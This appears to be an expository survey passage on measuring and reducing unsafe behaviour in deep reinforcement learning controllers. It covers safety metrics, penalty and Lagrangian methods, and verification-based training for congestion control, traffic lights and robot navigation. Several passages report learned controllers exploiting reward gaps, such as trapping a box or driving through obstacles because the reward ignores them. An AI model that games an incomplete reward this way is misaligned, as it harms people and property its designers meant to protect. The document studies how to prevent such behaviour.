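# Unsafe behaviour in deep reinforcement learning controllers: how it is measured and how well penalties reduce it

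## How learned controllers go wrong and how their errors are counted

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that actions with high scores become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. Engineers use this method to train controllers, which turn sensor readings into commands, for robots, road vehicles, Internet traffic, heating systems and insulin pumps. A controller can do its job well on average and still hit things, break limits or issue plainly wrong commands. The common remedy is a penalty, which subtracts points during training whenever something undesirable happens. How well penalties work depends partly on what one counts, which differs considerably between published studies.

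### The training loop

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In one, a pushable box stands between the starting cell and the goal. At every time step the controller receives the state (its own position and the box's) and picks an action (left, right, up or down). It then receives a reward of −1 for each step and +50 for entering the goal cell. The episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, which in deep reinforcement learning is the network. The standard letters, used in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are s for the state, a for the action, r for the reward and π for the policy.

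The network's first moves are more or less random. After each batch of episodes, a training algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes actions more probable if they led to a better return than the network usually gets from the same state. After many episodes, the controller heads straight for the goal.

Suppose the direct route takes 5 moves and pushes the box into a corner, from which it can't be retrieved, while a detour takes 7 moves and pushes the box aside so that it can still be retrieved. The returns are 45 and 43, so the controller learns the direct route. Leike and colleagues also score each episode with a second function that the controller never receives. This function subtracts 10 from the return if the box is in a corner, or 5 if it is against a wall, so the direct route scores 35 and the detour 43.

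The reward is at fault because it has no term for the box. Gaps like this are normal even when the designer is careful. A robot that carries things across a room should also avoid harming the vases, the furniture and the people, but Leike and colleagues consider it laborious and brittle to list all such conditions explicitly.

Even when nobody has forgotten anything, the return may barely differ between good and bad policies. *Saute RL* (2022) tested a simulated wheeled robot that drives to a goal among hazards. Ordinary training reached a task score of 2.96 with a mean safety cost of 19.88, while the paper's own method reached 2.81 with a mean safety cost of 0.22. The task scores varied by about 0.46 either way, so the two controllers would have seemed equally good on task score alone.

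Averages also hide rare events. A third method in the same comparison had a mean safety cost of only 1.02. At least 90% of its episodes had no safety cost, but the worst 1% had a cost of 39 or more. Similarly, if a crash lowers an episode's return by 100 points and happens once in a thousand episodes, it lowers the average return by only 0.1 points.

A success rate can leave out as much unsafe behaviour as a return can. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot manipulation policies that use camera images and written instructions. In 23.90% of all test runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety requirement. Policies of this type learn largely from demonstrations, so the figure isn't evidence about reward design, but it shows the same problem with how errors are counted.

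### Four kinds of undesirable behaviour

Harmful outcomes are the obvious kind: a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian.

A controller can break an operating limit without immediately hurting anyone. In four of the tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025), a simulated walking robot must move forward as fast as it can while staying under a speed limit, but it earns more reward by exceeding the limit.

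A controller can also take a clearly wrong action without causing an accident or exceeding a limit. Aurora, a learned controller for Internet sending rates, does this when it slows its traffic on an empty network.

The last kind of error is erratic commands. A motor command that swings from full forward to full reverse at every step can heat and wear out the motor without changing the task score.

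These errors need different measures. Collisions can be counted, but a broken limit also has a size and a duration. A wrong action does not show in the outcome, so someone has to define the right action in advance. Erratic commands show up only in the command signal, so Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, add up how fast the command changes over a run, separately from how well the system tracks its target.

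### The measures and their blind spots

Most studies record unsafe events with a cost signal that is separate from the reward. This convention comes largely from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. By default, the cost in Safety Gym is 1 at any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

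| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate per step | Steps over the limit, divided by all steps | Whether the violations sit in a few episodes or in all of them |
| Violation rate per episode | Episodes with at least one violation, divided by all episodes | How long each violation lasted and how bad it was |
| Total cost | Sum of the cost over an episode, usually averaged over episodes | Rare bad episodes; with a 0-or-1 cost, also severity |
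| Severity | Size of the excess, force of the impact, or length of the longest violation | How often violations happen |
| Cost rate in training | All costs during training, divided by all training steps | How the finished controller behaves |

Per-step and per-episode violation rates can differ greatly. For example, two controllers might each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. If one breaks the limit for a single step in every episode, and the other breaks it for 100 steps in only one episode, both have a per-step rate of 0.1%, but their per-episode rates are 100% and 1%. A "violation rate" is therefore close to useless unless the author specifies whether it is per step or per episode.

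Longer episodes also offer more chances to break a safety rule. *SafeManip* (2026) therefore counts violations per opportunity, meaning each occasion on which a safety rule applies. In its robot manipulation tests, runs that failed at the task had roughly 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as runs that succeeded, so longer exposure alone doesn't explain the failed runs' extra violations. Successful runs still broke a rule on 0.7% to 4.1% of occasions.

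Total cost doesn't show how long a controller stays in danger without a break. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total cost. The longest unbroken stay in the zone is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other, and they regard the longer stay as more dangerous. They propose a measure that divides the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch, and averages those values over batches. Because this measure tracks only duration, a brief violent crash would still look mild. Capturing its severity requires impact force or a similar measure. The existing option for rare disasters is the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes.

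Whether violations during training matter depends on where training takes place. Ray and colleagues expected a shift towards training in the real world, where early mistakes cause harm, so they report the cost rate over the whole of training. They concede that a run with violent swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run averages away a bad start. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) assume training in simulation, or somewhere equally contained, and judge only the finished controller. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting numbers aren't directly comparable.

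### Zero failures in 100 episodes

A test with no failures feels like proof of safety, and it is much weaker than that. If the true failure rate per episode is p, and episodes are independent, the chance of 100 clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

If a controller completes 100 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%. In general, when no failures occur, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The statistician Hanley gave this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may also be tempted to underestimate the risk after a run of operations without complications.

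The same rule can be used to work out how much testing a claim needs. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. A controller with a true failure rate of one in a hundred has a 37% chance of completing a 100-episode test without failing. These figures assume that the test episodes resemble the conditions of use, which is often the weaker of the two assumptions.

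### Doing nothing, and testing on a separate measure

A controller can avoid collisions by staying still. In the box world, a controller that pushes against a wall for all 100 steps gets a return of −100 and never touches the box. Any table of violations therefore needs a row for a controller that does nothing, so that readers can tell whether a controller with few violations is cautious or merely inactive.

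This happened when Ray and colleagues trained PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty on Safety Gym's four-legged robot. The cost in excess of the limit fell to about 2% of what ordinary PPO incurred, but the return fell to 0.0, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 1. The controller was therefore useless for its task, despite an excellent safety score.

Inactivity doesn't explain every low violation count. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) looked for failed but "safe" runs in which the robot never touched anything. Of the 81 combinations of policy and test, 70 had no such runs, and the highest share in any combination was 7.2%. Doing nothing can also cause harm. An insulin pump that delivers no insulin injures the patient, and a car that stops dead on a motorway is a hazard. The baseline measures how much harm inaction does in a particular system.

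A related precaution is to judge the controller by something other than the signal that trained it. Training reduces whatever the designer penalises, sometimes in ways the designer didn't foresee. If the penalty covers only boxes in corners, a controller that leaves the box stuck against a wall incurs no penalty, even though it has the same basic fault. Also, once the reward contains a penalty, returns from runs with different penalty weights can't be meaningfully compared, because they are in different units. Agyei and colleagues train four learned controllers on the same quadratic cost that defines their classical controller, then compare all five on standard engineering measures such as overshoot, settling time and control effort.

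### Three basic remedies

The simplest remedy subtracts the cost from the reward at every step:

new reward = r − w·c

In the box world, let the cost c be 1 for an episode that leaves the box in a corner, and let w be the penalty weight. The direct route is then worth 45 − w and the detour 43, so the detour is the better choice only when w is above 2. Sparing the box lowers the task score by 2 points, which is the requirement's shadow price. If w is above 145, trapping the box scores worse than the −100 for standing still, so a controller that hasn't yet found the detour scores best, among the behaviours it has tried, by never moving. Ray and colleagues describe the same two failures in general terms, noting that too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour and that too severe a penalty may prevent the controller from learning anything.

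In a real task nobody knows the threshold beforehand. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that a weight sets a trade-off rather than a level of safety, so the designer has to guess a weight, do a full training run, measure the result and guess again. In one of their examples, on the size of a neural network, it took seven runs to hit the target. Some targets can't be hit with any weight. If the rule were "trap the box in at most half of all episodes", the controller would still trap it every time with a weight below 2 and never with a weight above 2. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same kind of jump occurs in a one-variable problem, where the solution for every weight either ignores the limit or goes far beyond what it requires. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and direct their criticism at the use of penalties for non-negotiable requirements.

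The second remedy states the limit outright. A constrained Markov decision process is the training problem described above plus a cost and a ceiling on it:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the limit on that cost. Ray and colleagues set d at 25, which with a 0-or-1 cost permits unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps. The designer can now set the limit in meaningful units. But the limit applies to an average, so a robot that spends one episode in forty entirely inside the hazard zone and the other thirty-nine outside it has an average cost of exactly 25 and meets the limit. Wagner and colleagues think such a limit suits wear or battery use but not collisions with people, for which they require the probability of any cost to be zero.

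A formula with a limit in it still needs an algorithm that enforces the limit. The Lagrangian method, the third remedy, keeps the penalty but lets training set its weight. The weight is now called the multiplier and written λ. Training seeks the policy that maximises

R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

and after each round of policy training it adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(C − d))

where C is the cost just measured and η a step size. The multiplier goes up while the cost exceeds the limit and down when there is room to spare. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, supplies typical settings: a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Say the first measured cost is 50.

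- Step 1: λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876
- Step 2, after the cost has dropped to 15: λ = 0.876 + 0.035 × (15 − 25) = 0.526

SafePO then divides by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost sum to 1. The weight on cost is about 0.47 after the first step and about 0.34 after the second.

The multiplier changes only after a cost is measured, so it lags behind the controller's behaviour. In the box world with the half-of-all-episodes rule, λ would rise above 2, the controller would switch to the detour, the cost would fall to zero, λ would fall back below 2, and the box would end up in the corner again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified such oscillation and overshoot as a cause of violations during training. They added terms that respond to the current excess cost and its trend, but these terms don't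 reliably help. *Saute RL* found no significant gain from them after considerable tuning, and in Spoor and colleagues' tests neither version of the update performed consistently better. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still addresses the problem of a penalty that takes effect only after a violation and can lag behind the policy.

Sources disagree about how much tuning the Lagrangian method saves. Ramirez and colleagues found that it reached the required level with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight on the same grid did. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual for another library, warns that a large starting value or step size can ruin the reward and a small one can allow violations. Ramirez and colleagues used a small classification problem, where the cost is easy to measure precisely. In reinforcement learning, the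 cost has to be estimated from noisy episodes, so the manual's warning is probably the better guide there.

### What a fair test reports

Studies should report errors and task performance together, for the same controller in the same episodes. SafeVLA-Bench classifies every run by whether the task succeeded and whether the run was safe, giving four categories. This is hard to improve on because it exposes both controllers that stay safe by doing little and controllers that complete the task unsafely.

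Testing a single penalty weight shows only one point on the trade-off between return and safety, and a badly chosen weight can make any method look poor. Spoor and colleagues trained controllers at 25 fixed weights on each of eight tasks. They found that the return lost for extra safety differed between tasks and between limits within one task, so they recommend testing several limits as well. Fewer weights can be enough if the rule for choosing among them is explicit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the one with the fewest violations among those that didn't clearly reduce the return. The paper also reports that no weight kept the return high enough on one task with a wheeled robot.

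Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their random choices, can also produce very different controllers. On a task with a cost limit of 25, one method in Spoor and colleagues' study had a mean cost of 16.76 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 28.28. At least one of the ten runs must have broken the limit to produce a spread that wide. Ray and colleagues and Eckel and colleagues each used three seeds, as was common, and could easily have missed such a run.

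Tests should also include conditions that were absent from training. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, which stops a controller from memorising a layout, but by default the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training ones. Agyei and colleagues add sensor noise, delays, motor limits and outside disturbances, then fly a real quadrotor. The classical controller was competitive in several of the ordinary tests, but it became unstable when motor limits and unmodelled dynamics were combined, while the learned controllers stayed stable.

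## Internet congestion control and traffic lights: penalties learned from labelled mistakes

Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, build a penalty from examples of mistakes. They reason that an engineer can often recognise a bad decision without being able to write a rule that covers every such decision. They label thousands of decisions as desirable or undesirable, fit a classifier to the labels, and retrain the controller with a lower reward whenever the classifier flags an action. They tested this on an Internet congestion controller, a traffic light and the game Snake. The share of undesirable actions fell by about 60% to 93%, with little or no loss of reward. However, the experiments are a weak test of the reasoning behind the method, because the labels in all three cases came from a written rule.

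### Three controllers and their mistakes

A congestion controller sets how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast makes packets queue up along the route and some get lost, while sending too slowly leaves capacity unused. Aurora uses a neural network to set the rate. At each step, the network receives three measurements for each of the last ten steps: the latency ratio (current delay divided by the lowest delay so far), the latency gradient (whether delay is rising or falling) and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets received). It outputs a number that raises the sending rate if positive and lowers it if negative, and the number's size determines by how much.

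Aurora's mistake is to lower the sending rate when delay is low and almost no packets are lost. One such cut does little harm, but repeated cuts compound. If each cut lowered the rate by 2%, a hundred in a row would leave about 13% of the original rate.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues had already shown in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) that Aurora can do this indefinitely. They checked four requirements with a formal verifier, a program that searches whole ranges of inputs for a violation instead of sampling them. "Excellent" here means no packet loss and a delay within 1% of the minimum. "Heavy loss" means at least half the packets are lost while delay stays near the minimum, as happens on a link with little buffer space.

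| Conditions over the last ten steps | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Don't hold the same rate forever | No violation in cycles of up to 10 steps |
| Excellent | Raise the rate eventually | Violated: the rate can fall to the minimum and stay there |
| Heavy loss | Lower the rate immediately | Violated: the rate can stay unchanged |
| Heavy loss | Don't hold or raise the rate forever | No violation in cycles of up to 8 steps; longer searches ran out of time |

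The verifier couldn't handle Aurora's original activation functions, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them and retrained the network, which then earned a similar reward. Their results therefore apply to the retrained network, not directly to the original. Where they found no violation, the result covers only short cycles. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later applied k-induction to Aurora, a technique that can extend a proof to runs of any length.

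A counterexample proves that a mistake is possible but doesn't show how often it happens in use. Eliyahu and colleagues also checked the network during training, which makes their study useful for reward design. The two requirements that the finished network met already held after the first of seven training episodes, while the two it failed never held. The researchers suspect that the reward punishes a few unwanted situations heavily, so the network quickly learns to avoid those and never learns to avoid the others. If so, longer training on the same reward wouldn't help, and the reward would have to change.

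The traffic light controls a junction with eight lanes, each divided into ten segments. Its network receives 80 yes-or-no inputs, each showing whether there are cars in one segment. It picks one of four settings: north–south traffic, north–south left turns, east–west traffic or east–west left turns. Carmel and Katz count a decision as undesirable if cars fill the two segments nearest the junction in some lane but the green light goes to empty lanes.

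In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples and must avoid the walls and the snake's own tail. The controller earns 10 points for eating an apple, 1 for moving closer to it, −1 for moving away and −100 for dying. The undesirable behaviour is turning away from the apple when the snake is heading for it and no obstacle is nearby.

These mistakes are mostly performance errors, such as a slow download, a longer wait at a junction or a few wasted moves in a game, which don't injure anyone. The traffic light can't send crossing streams of cars into each other, because none of its four settings gives them green at the same time. This matters for the results because avoiding a pointless mistake should normally improve performance on the task, while avoiding a danger often makes it worse.

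### From labels to a modified reward

The method starts with an ordinary trained controller or recordings of its training. A person labels state-action pairs (a situation and what the controller did in it) as desirable or undesirable. For Aurora, a pair was undesirable if delay was very low, all ten sending ratios were below 1.2 and the controller lowered its rate.

Next, the engineer chooses the features that the classifier may use. Carmel and Katz call the rules for making features a grammar. Aurora's inputs form a sliding window, in which each new reading pushes out the oldest, so its grammar includes the readings themselves, differences between nearby readings, the signs of those differences, and averages over two or three readings. With the controller's action, there are 70 features. The grammar for traffic treats each lane as its own window. Snake's inputs aren't a time series, so its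 grammar compares directions, for example whether the snake is heading toward the apple.

The classifier is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a classification. Carmel and Katz chose trees because people can read them. In Aurora's tree, one branch classes every action above zero as desirable, since only cuts to the sending rate are labelled undesirable. Another classes the action as undesirable if four particular sending ratios are below 1.195 and an average of three is below 1.2. The full tree is nine questions deep and classifies over 99.5% of the pairs correctly.

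An engineer then inspects the tree and corrects it if the labels were poor or incomplete. The choice of features affects how deep, accurate and easy to interpret the tree is. The traffic tree reached over 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on desirable and on undesirable pairs) at a depth of ten. When Carmel and Katz fitted a tree to the same data with Snake's grammar, it needed a depth of twenty to reach 98%, and they found it harder to interpret.

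Finally, training begins again with the tree in the loop. If the tree flags an action, the program changes that step's reward r with a modifier m between 0 and 1:

- if r is zero or positive, the new reward is r × m
- if r is negative, the new reward is r ÷ m

A modifier m of 1 leaves the reward unchanged, and smaller values give larger penalties. With m = 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10, so the mistake lowers the reward by 9 points in both cases. A reward of 1 becomes 0.1, a drop of only 0.9 points, and a reward of 0 stays 0, so the mistake is not penalised.

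The penalty therefore depends on what else happened in that step, not on how bad the mistake was. In Snake, when the tree flags a turn at this setting, the penalty is 9 points if the turn takes the snake away from the apple. It is 0.9 points if the turn still brings the snake closer because the apple lies diagonally ahead.

The zero point of the reward scale also affects the size of the penalty, although it is often arbitrary. Suppose a designer adds 5 to every reward in a task with episodes of fixed length. The best policy stays the same, but a reward of −1 becomes 4, which the modifier reduces to 0.4, so the penalty shrinks from 9 points to 3.6.

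The plain subtraction r − w·c has neither problem. Carmel and Katz call their choice of formula quite arbitrary and say others would fit into the same loop. One of their suggestions, potential-based shaping, would be a poor substitute because the terms it adds are designed to leave the best policy unchanged. It can speed up learning, but it can't deter a mistake that increases total reward.

The published pseudocode also, oddly, scales the reward for the previous action according to whether the tree flags the current one. This may be only a slip in the listing, but if the real program did the same, it would penalise the action just before each mistake.

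### How far the mistakes fell

| | Aurora | Traffic light | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable pairs (approx.) | 11,000 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| Desirable pairs (approx.) | 11,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| Modifiers tried | Nine values, from 1 down to 0.01 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | Same five as for traffic |
| Models per modifier | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in the undesirable ratio | About 60% | About 89.4% | About 93% |
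| Reward | Generally higher with small modifiers | Higher | About 1.5% lower |
| Extra training time | Up to 38% | About 11% per episode | About 1% |

The undesirable ratio is the rate of violations per step. In all three systems, it fell as the modifier got smaller. The evidence is strongest for Aurora, with nine settings and 45 models, because a steady trend across nine settings is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two groups of five models.

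The percentages are relative reductions, so the remaining error rate depends on the original one. For the traffic light, about 15% of the labelled pairs were undesirable. If the original controller made undesirable decisions at that rate, a reduction of 89.4% leaves about 1.5% of decisions undesirable, or one in 65. Carmel and Katz write that the behaviour "barely occurs anymore", which is a fair description for a traffic light but would be a poor one for a dangerous error at the same rate.

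The 11% overhead for traffic is only the extra time per episode. Models with small modifiers also took about 30 to 40 more iterations to converge, so their total training overhead was higher.

Carmel and Katz also compared their method with VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and uses the tree as the controller because it is easier to verify. On the traffic task, the VIPER tree made far fewer undesirable decisions than the original network, and the network retrained with a modifier of 0.1 made far fewer still. In Snake, the tree made slightly fewer than the original network, and the retrained network made the fewest.

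The paper's statements about reward contradict each other. Its description of the traffic results puts VIPER slightly ahead of the retrained network, but its summary of the comparison puts the retrained network ahead in both tasks. The Snake results also conflict, with a loss of about 1.5% after retraining in the main experiment but a score slightly above the original in the VIPER comparison. With four models per setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the safest reading is that reward in Snake hardly changed.

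Carmel and Katz consider their trees easier to understand than VIPER's, partly because they are smaller, with 511 nodes against 3,139 for traffic and 211 against 241 for Snake. The comparison isn't like for like, because a VIPER tree chooses an action in every situation, whereas Carmel and Katz's only detects one kind of mistake, and their controller is still a neural network that nobody can read.

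### What the labels leave out

The method's main advantage is meant to be that nobody has to specify the mistake in advance. Carmel and Katz give this as a reason for not comparing it with most other safe reinforcement learning methods, which do need a specification. But they had a specification in every case. The Aurora labels came from thresholds, and the tree recovered them, with values of 1.195 and 1.2 for a labelling threshold of 1.2. They could have put the labelling rule straight into the reward and skipped the tree. Without that comparison, the experiments show only that a penalty for a known mistake works. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a tree can capture a mistake that an expert recognises but can't describe. Human labels would also contain disagreements and slips, and a tree fitted to them would probably be less than 99% accurate.

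The rule for Aurora is itself questionable. A sending ratio of 1.2 means that six packets were sent for every five that arrived, so about 17% were lost. Eliyahu and colleagues called conditions excellent only when the ratio was exactly 1. Under the looser rule, the controller makes a "mistake" if it slows down while losing one packet in six, although slowing down may well be right then.

The tree has even less information, because all its features except the action come from the sending ratio and none measure delay. It could therefore flag a controller for slowing down when a queue is building up but no packets have been lost yet, which is what a good controller should do. Such cases must have been rare among the labelled pairs, given the tree's accuracy on them, but a retrained controller may end up in situations that the original seldom reached. Carmel and Katz think the behaviour fell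 by only 60% in Aurora because it was so common at the start. Another possible reason is that some of the flagged cuts in sending rate were sensible, so the ordinary reward for low loss and low delay worked against the penalty.

The ratio also counts only mistaken rate cuts, so a controller that raised its rate at every step would have a perfect score of zero. Aurora's reward falls with delay and packet loss, and reward generally rose after retraining, so the retrained controllers can't have been that bad. But Carmel and Katz also describe Aurora raising its rate on a congested network as a fault. They penalised cuts on a good network and don't report whether increases on a congested one became more common. They also didn't run the verifier on the retrained network, although Katz had helped to develop it, so the controller might still keep cutting its rate down to the minimum, even with 60%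 fewer individual mistakes.

Carmel and Katz also don't specify whether they counted mistakes at test time with the original labelling rule or with the tree. If they used the tree, they judged the controller by the same signal that trained it, and the tree's errors would distort the count. If the tree misclassifies nearly 1% of traffic decisions, its errors are almost as large as the 1.5% mistake rate it is supposed to measure. The labelling rule was available and would have been the better choice.

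The evidence on task performance has a similar weakness, because Carmel and Katz measure it only by reward. They don't report Aurora's throughput or delay, the waiting times at the junction, or the number of apples eaten.

The rise in reward makes sense because the flagged actions were bad for the task: an unnecessary cut wastes capacity, and a green light for an empty lane lets nobody through. Carmel and Katz make this point about traffic. In the box world, sparing the box lowered the reward by 2 points, and the penalty had to outweigh that loss. Here, avoiding the flagged actions apparently lowered the reward by almost nothing, or even raised it, so the penalty mainly served as a hint. It marked an action as bad immediately, whereas the ordinary reward would have shown this only later and mixed up with the effects of many other actions. This makes the method attractive for removing silly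 mistakes, but the results are little guide to what happens when the undesirable action increases the reward.

### Training against a stated property

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) specify the rule explicitly instead of learning it from labelled mistakes. Their system, since renamed *Canopy*, adds a verifier to the training loop and rewards the controller according to how close it comes to provably following the rule.

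They start from Orca, another learned congestion controller. Orca lets Cubic, a standard hand-written algorithm, set the congestion window (the amount of data allowed in transit at once) from moment to moment. At regular intervals, Orca's neural network multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2a), where a lies between −1 and 1, so it can cut the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. On one test link with low delay, Cubic's windows were above 100 but Orca repeatedly cut them to below 50, which is essentially the same mistake Aurora makes.

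The rule that Yang and colleagues impose has two parts, and they call it the performance property. They scale queueing delay from 0 to 1:

- if recent delays have all been 0.75 or more, the window must not grow
- if recent delays have all been 0.25 or less, the window must not shrink

The rule covers mistakes in both directions, so a controller can't satisfy it by always speeding up. At each training step, the verifier takes the whole range of low delays, keeps the other inputs at their observed values, and calculates an interval that contains every change in the window that the network could make. It does the same for high delays. The score for each delay range is the share of its interval that the rule allows. If the interval for low delays runs from −2 to +6, the rule allows changes from 0 to +6, and the score is 6/8 = 0.75. Full compliance scores 1 and complete violation scores 0. A pass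 or fail score would give the network little to learn from, because the network would fail nearly every time at first.

The training signal combines the ordinary reward R with the average score V for the two parts:

(1 − λ)·R + λ·V

Yang and colleagues begin with a constrained problem, in which the controller must satisfy the rule, and derive a form with a multiplier, λ. They then fix λ in advance, so in practice the method is a weighted penalty. It needs a well-chosen weight, as such penalties usually do, and it doesn't guarantee that the finished controller obeys the rule everywhere.

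With λ = 0.25, the verifier could prove compliance across the whole high-delay range at 50% to 66% of test steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as many as for Orca. For low delays, it could do so at 62% to 71% of steps, 1.8 to 6.5 times as many. The controller would also comply at some of the remaining steps, but the verifier fails to certify them because its intervals are wider than the true range of outputs.

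These scores come from the same kind of check that trained the controller, but Yang and colleagues also measured queueing delay and bandwidth use, which users of the network would notice. They ran 22 bandwidth traces, 18 artificial and four from real networks, five times each. The 95th percentile of queueing delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. Use of the available bandwidth rose by 0.1% to 5% on the small-buffer links. It fell by 7.5% on highly variable links with large buffers, because the rule doesn't forbid cuts in the window until the queue has nearly drained.

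This penalty also reduced bandwidth use, and a larger weight reduced it further. Compared with λ = 0.25, a weight of 0.5 cut delay by another 32% but bandwidth use by 8.2%. At 0.75, the reductions were 42% and 10.1%. Training also slowed from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2, a much larger slowdown than the decision tree's 38% overhead.

The training curves help to explain why the extra term is necessary. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca without it, the compliance score fell as the reward rose, so the ordinary reward was pushing the controller away from the rule. Eliyahu and colleagues had found a different problem in Aurora, which never learned some requirements.

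Yang and colleagues trained another version to resist measurement noise, under a rule that an error of up to 5% in the observed delay may change the window by no more than 1%. The verifier could certify 44% to 70% of this version's steps, compared with fewer than 5% of Orca's. When they added random noise of up to 5% to the delay readings, Orca's bandwidth use fell by up to 18% and the new version's by at most 2%.

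Tests by another group suggest the same. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a second reinforcement learning agent to create difficult conditions for congestion controllers, within set limits. In one experiment, the agent distorted a delay measurement, the minimum round-trip time, by up to 50%. In another, it varied the link's bandwidth.

| Controller | Loss of bandwidth use, distorted delay | Loss of bandwidth use, hostile bandwidth |
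|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned, with a property) | 3% | 7% |
| Orca (learned) | 8% | 12% |
| Vegas (hand-written) | 10% | 17% |
| BBR (hand-written) | 15% | Not in this test |
| Cubic (hand-written) | Not in this test | 19% |

Canopy lost less performance than Orca in both experiments, under disturbances that Canopy's designers hadn't chosen. Both learned controllers also lost less than the hand-written ones, so the faults in Aurora and Orca are no reason to assume that older algorithms are safer. However, these results are averages over three runs and measure lost performance, so a controller could do well on them and still occasionally make an absurd decision.

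Chen and colleagues then retrained Orca on the hostile bandwidth traces without any penalty. Its bandwidth use under hostile conditions rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, with no increase in queueing delay and a change of less than 1% in normal conditions. This may be the simpler remedy for mistakes that already hurt the task, because they lower the ordinary reward as long as training includes the situations in which they happen. It wouldn't help with a requirement that conflicts with the reward, such as the limit on window growth at high delay.

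Whichever remedy engineers choose, they have to check the controller after the last round of training. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, verified successive versions of Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the picture quality of streamed video. One requirement was that a faster connection shouldn't lead to much lower quality. Compliance generally improved during training, but some parts of the requirement that the verifier had proved for an earlier version failed in a later one, and a few violations remained at the end.

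Zangooei and colleagues tested CMARS, a controller that divides up the capacity of a mobile network, and found an error that ordinary testing would probably miss. With the network almost idle, the controller assigned 3 units of capacity to a group of users. Shifting the inputs by no more than a thousandth of their range raised this to 29.

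## Robot navigation: penalising risky decisions before a collision

Most of the penalties described so far apply when a controller makes a mistake, so a robot that has to avoid obstacles must learn from crashes. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, penalise the robot earlier. When it comes close to an obstacle, their program feeds the network thousands of variations on the situation, calculates the fraction in which the robot would drive into the obstacle, and subtracts that fraction from the reward. In an environment not used in training, this penalty reduced collisions by about two-thirds, but the robot also reached about a quarter fewer goals. With a plain penalty for each collision, the robot collided more often and reached fewer goals than it did with this method. However, the method depends heavily on which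 dangerous situations its rules cover.

### What a collision signal leaves out

The robot is a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled machine common in research, and it has to reach a target without a map. At each step, the network receives 11 laser distance readings plus the distance and direction of the target, and picks one of a few combinations of forward and turning speed. The reward is 1 for reaching the target. At all other steps, it is how much closer the robot has moved to the target, minus a small time penalty.

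In the main experiments, the laser detects the obstacles, but the simulated robot can drive through them. Each collision only triggers a cost signal. The reward has no term for obstacles, so taking a shortcut through one earns more reward, as pushing the box into the corner did in the box world.

A robot learns slowly from a cost that is 1 on collision and 0 otherwise. A robot that misses a wall by a millimetre gets the same 0 as one that keeps a metre away, and a collision marks only one action in one state as unsafe. If the robot hits a wall by driving forward while the target is on its left, the cost gives no information about driving forward at the same wall with the target on the right, which is just as unsafe. A neural network transfers some of what it learns to similar inputs, but Marchesini and colleagues argue that the robot still has to visit many unsafe states first. Constrained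 methods typically also learn to estimate future cost from the same sparse signal.

### Safety properties and the violation share

A safety property combines a region of inputs with an action that the controller must not choose there. Marchesini and colleagues wrote three by hand: don't go forward if there is an obstacle close ahead, don't turn left if there is one close on the left, and don't turn right if there is one close on the right. The first has these intervals:

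- front laser reading: 0 to 0.05
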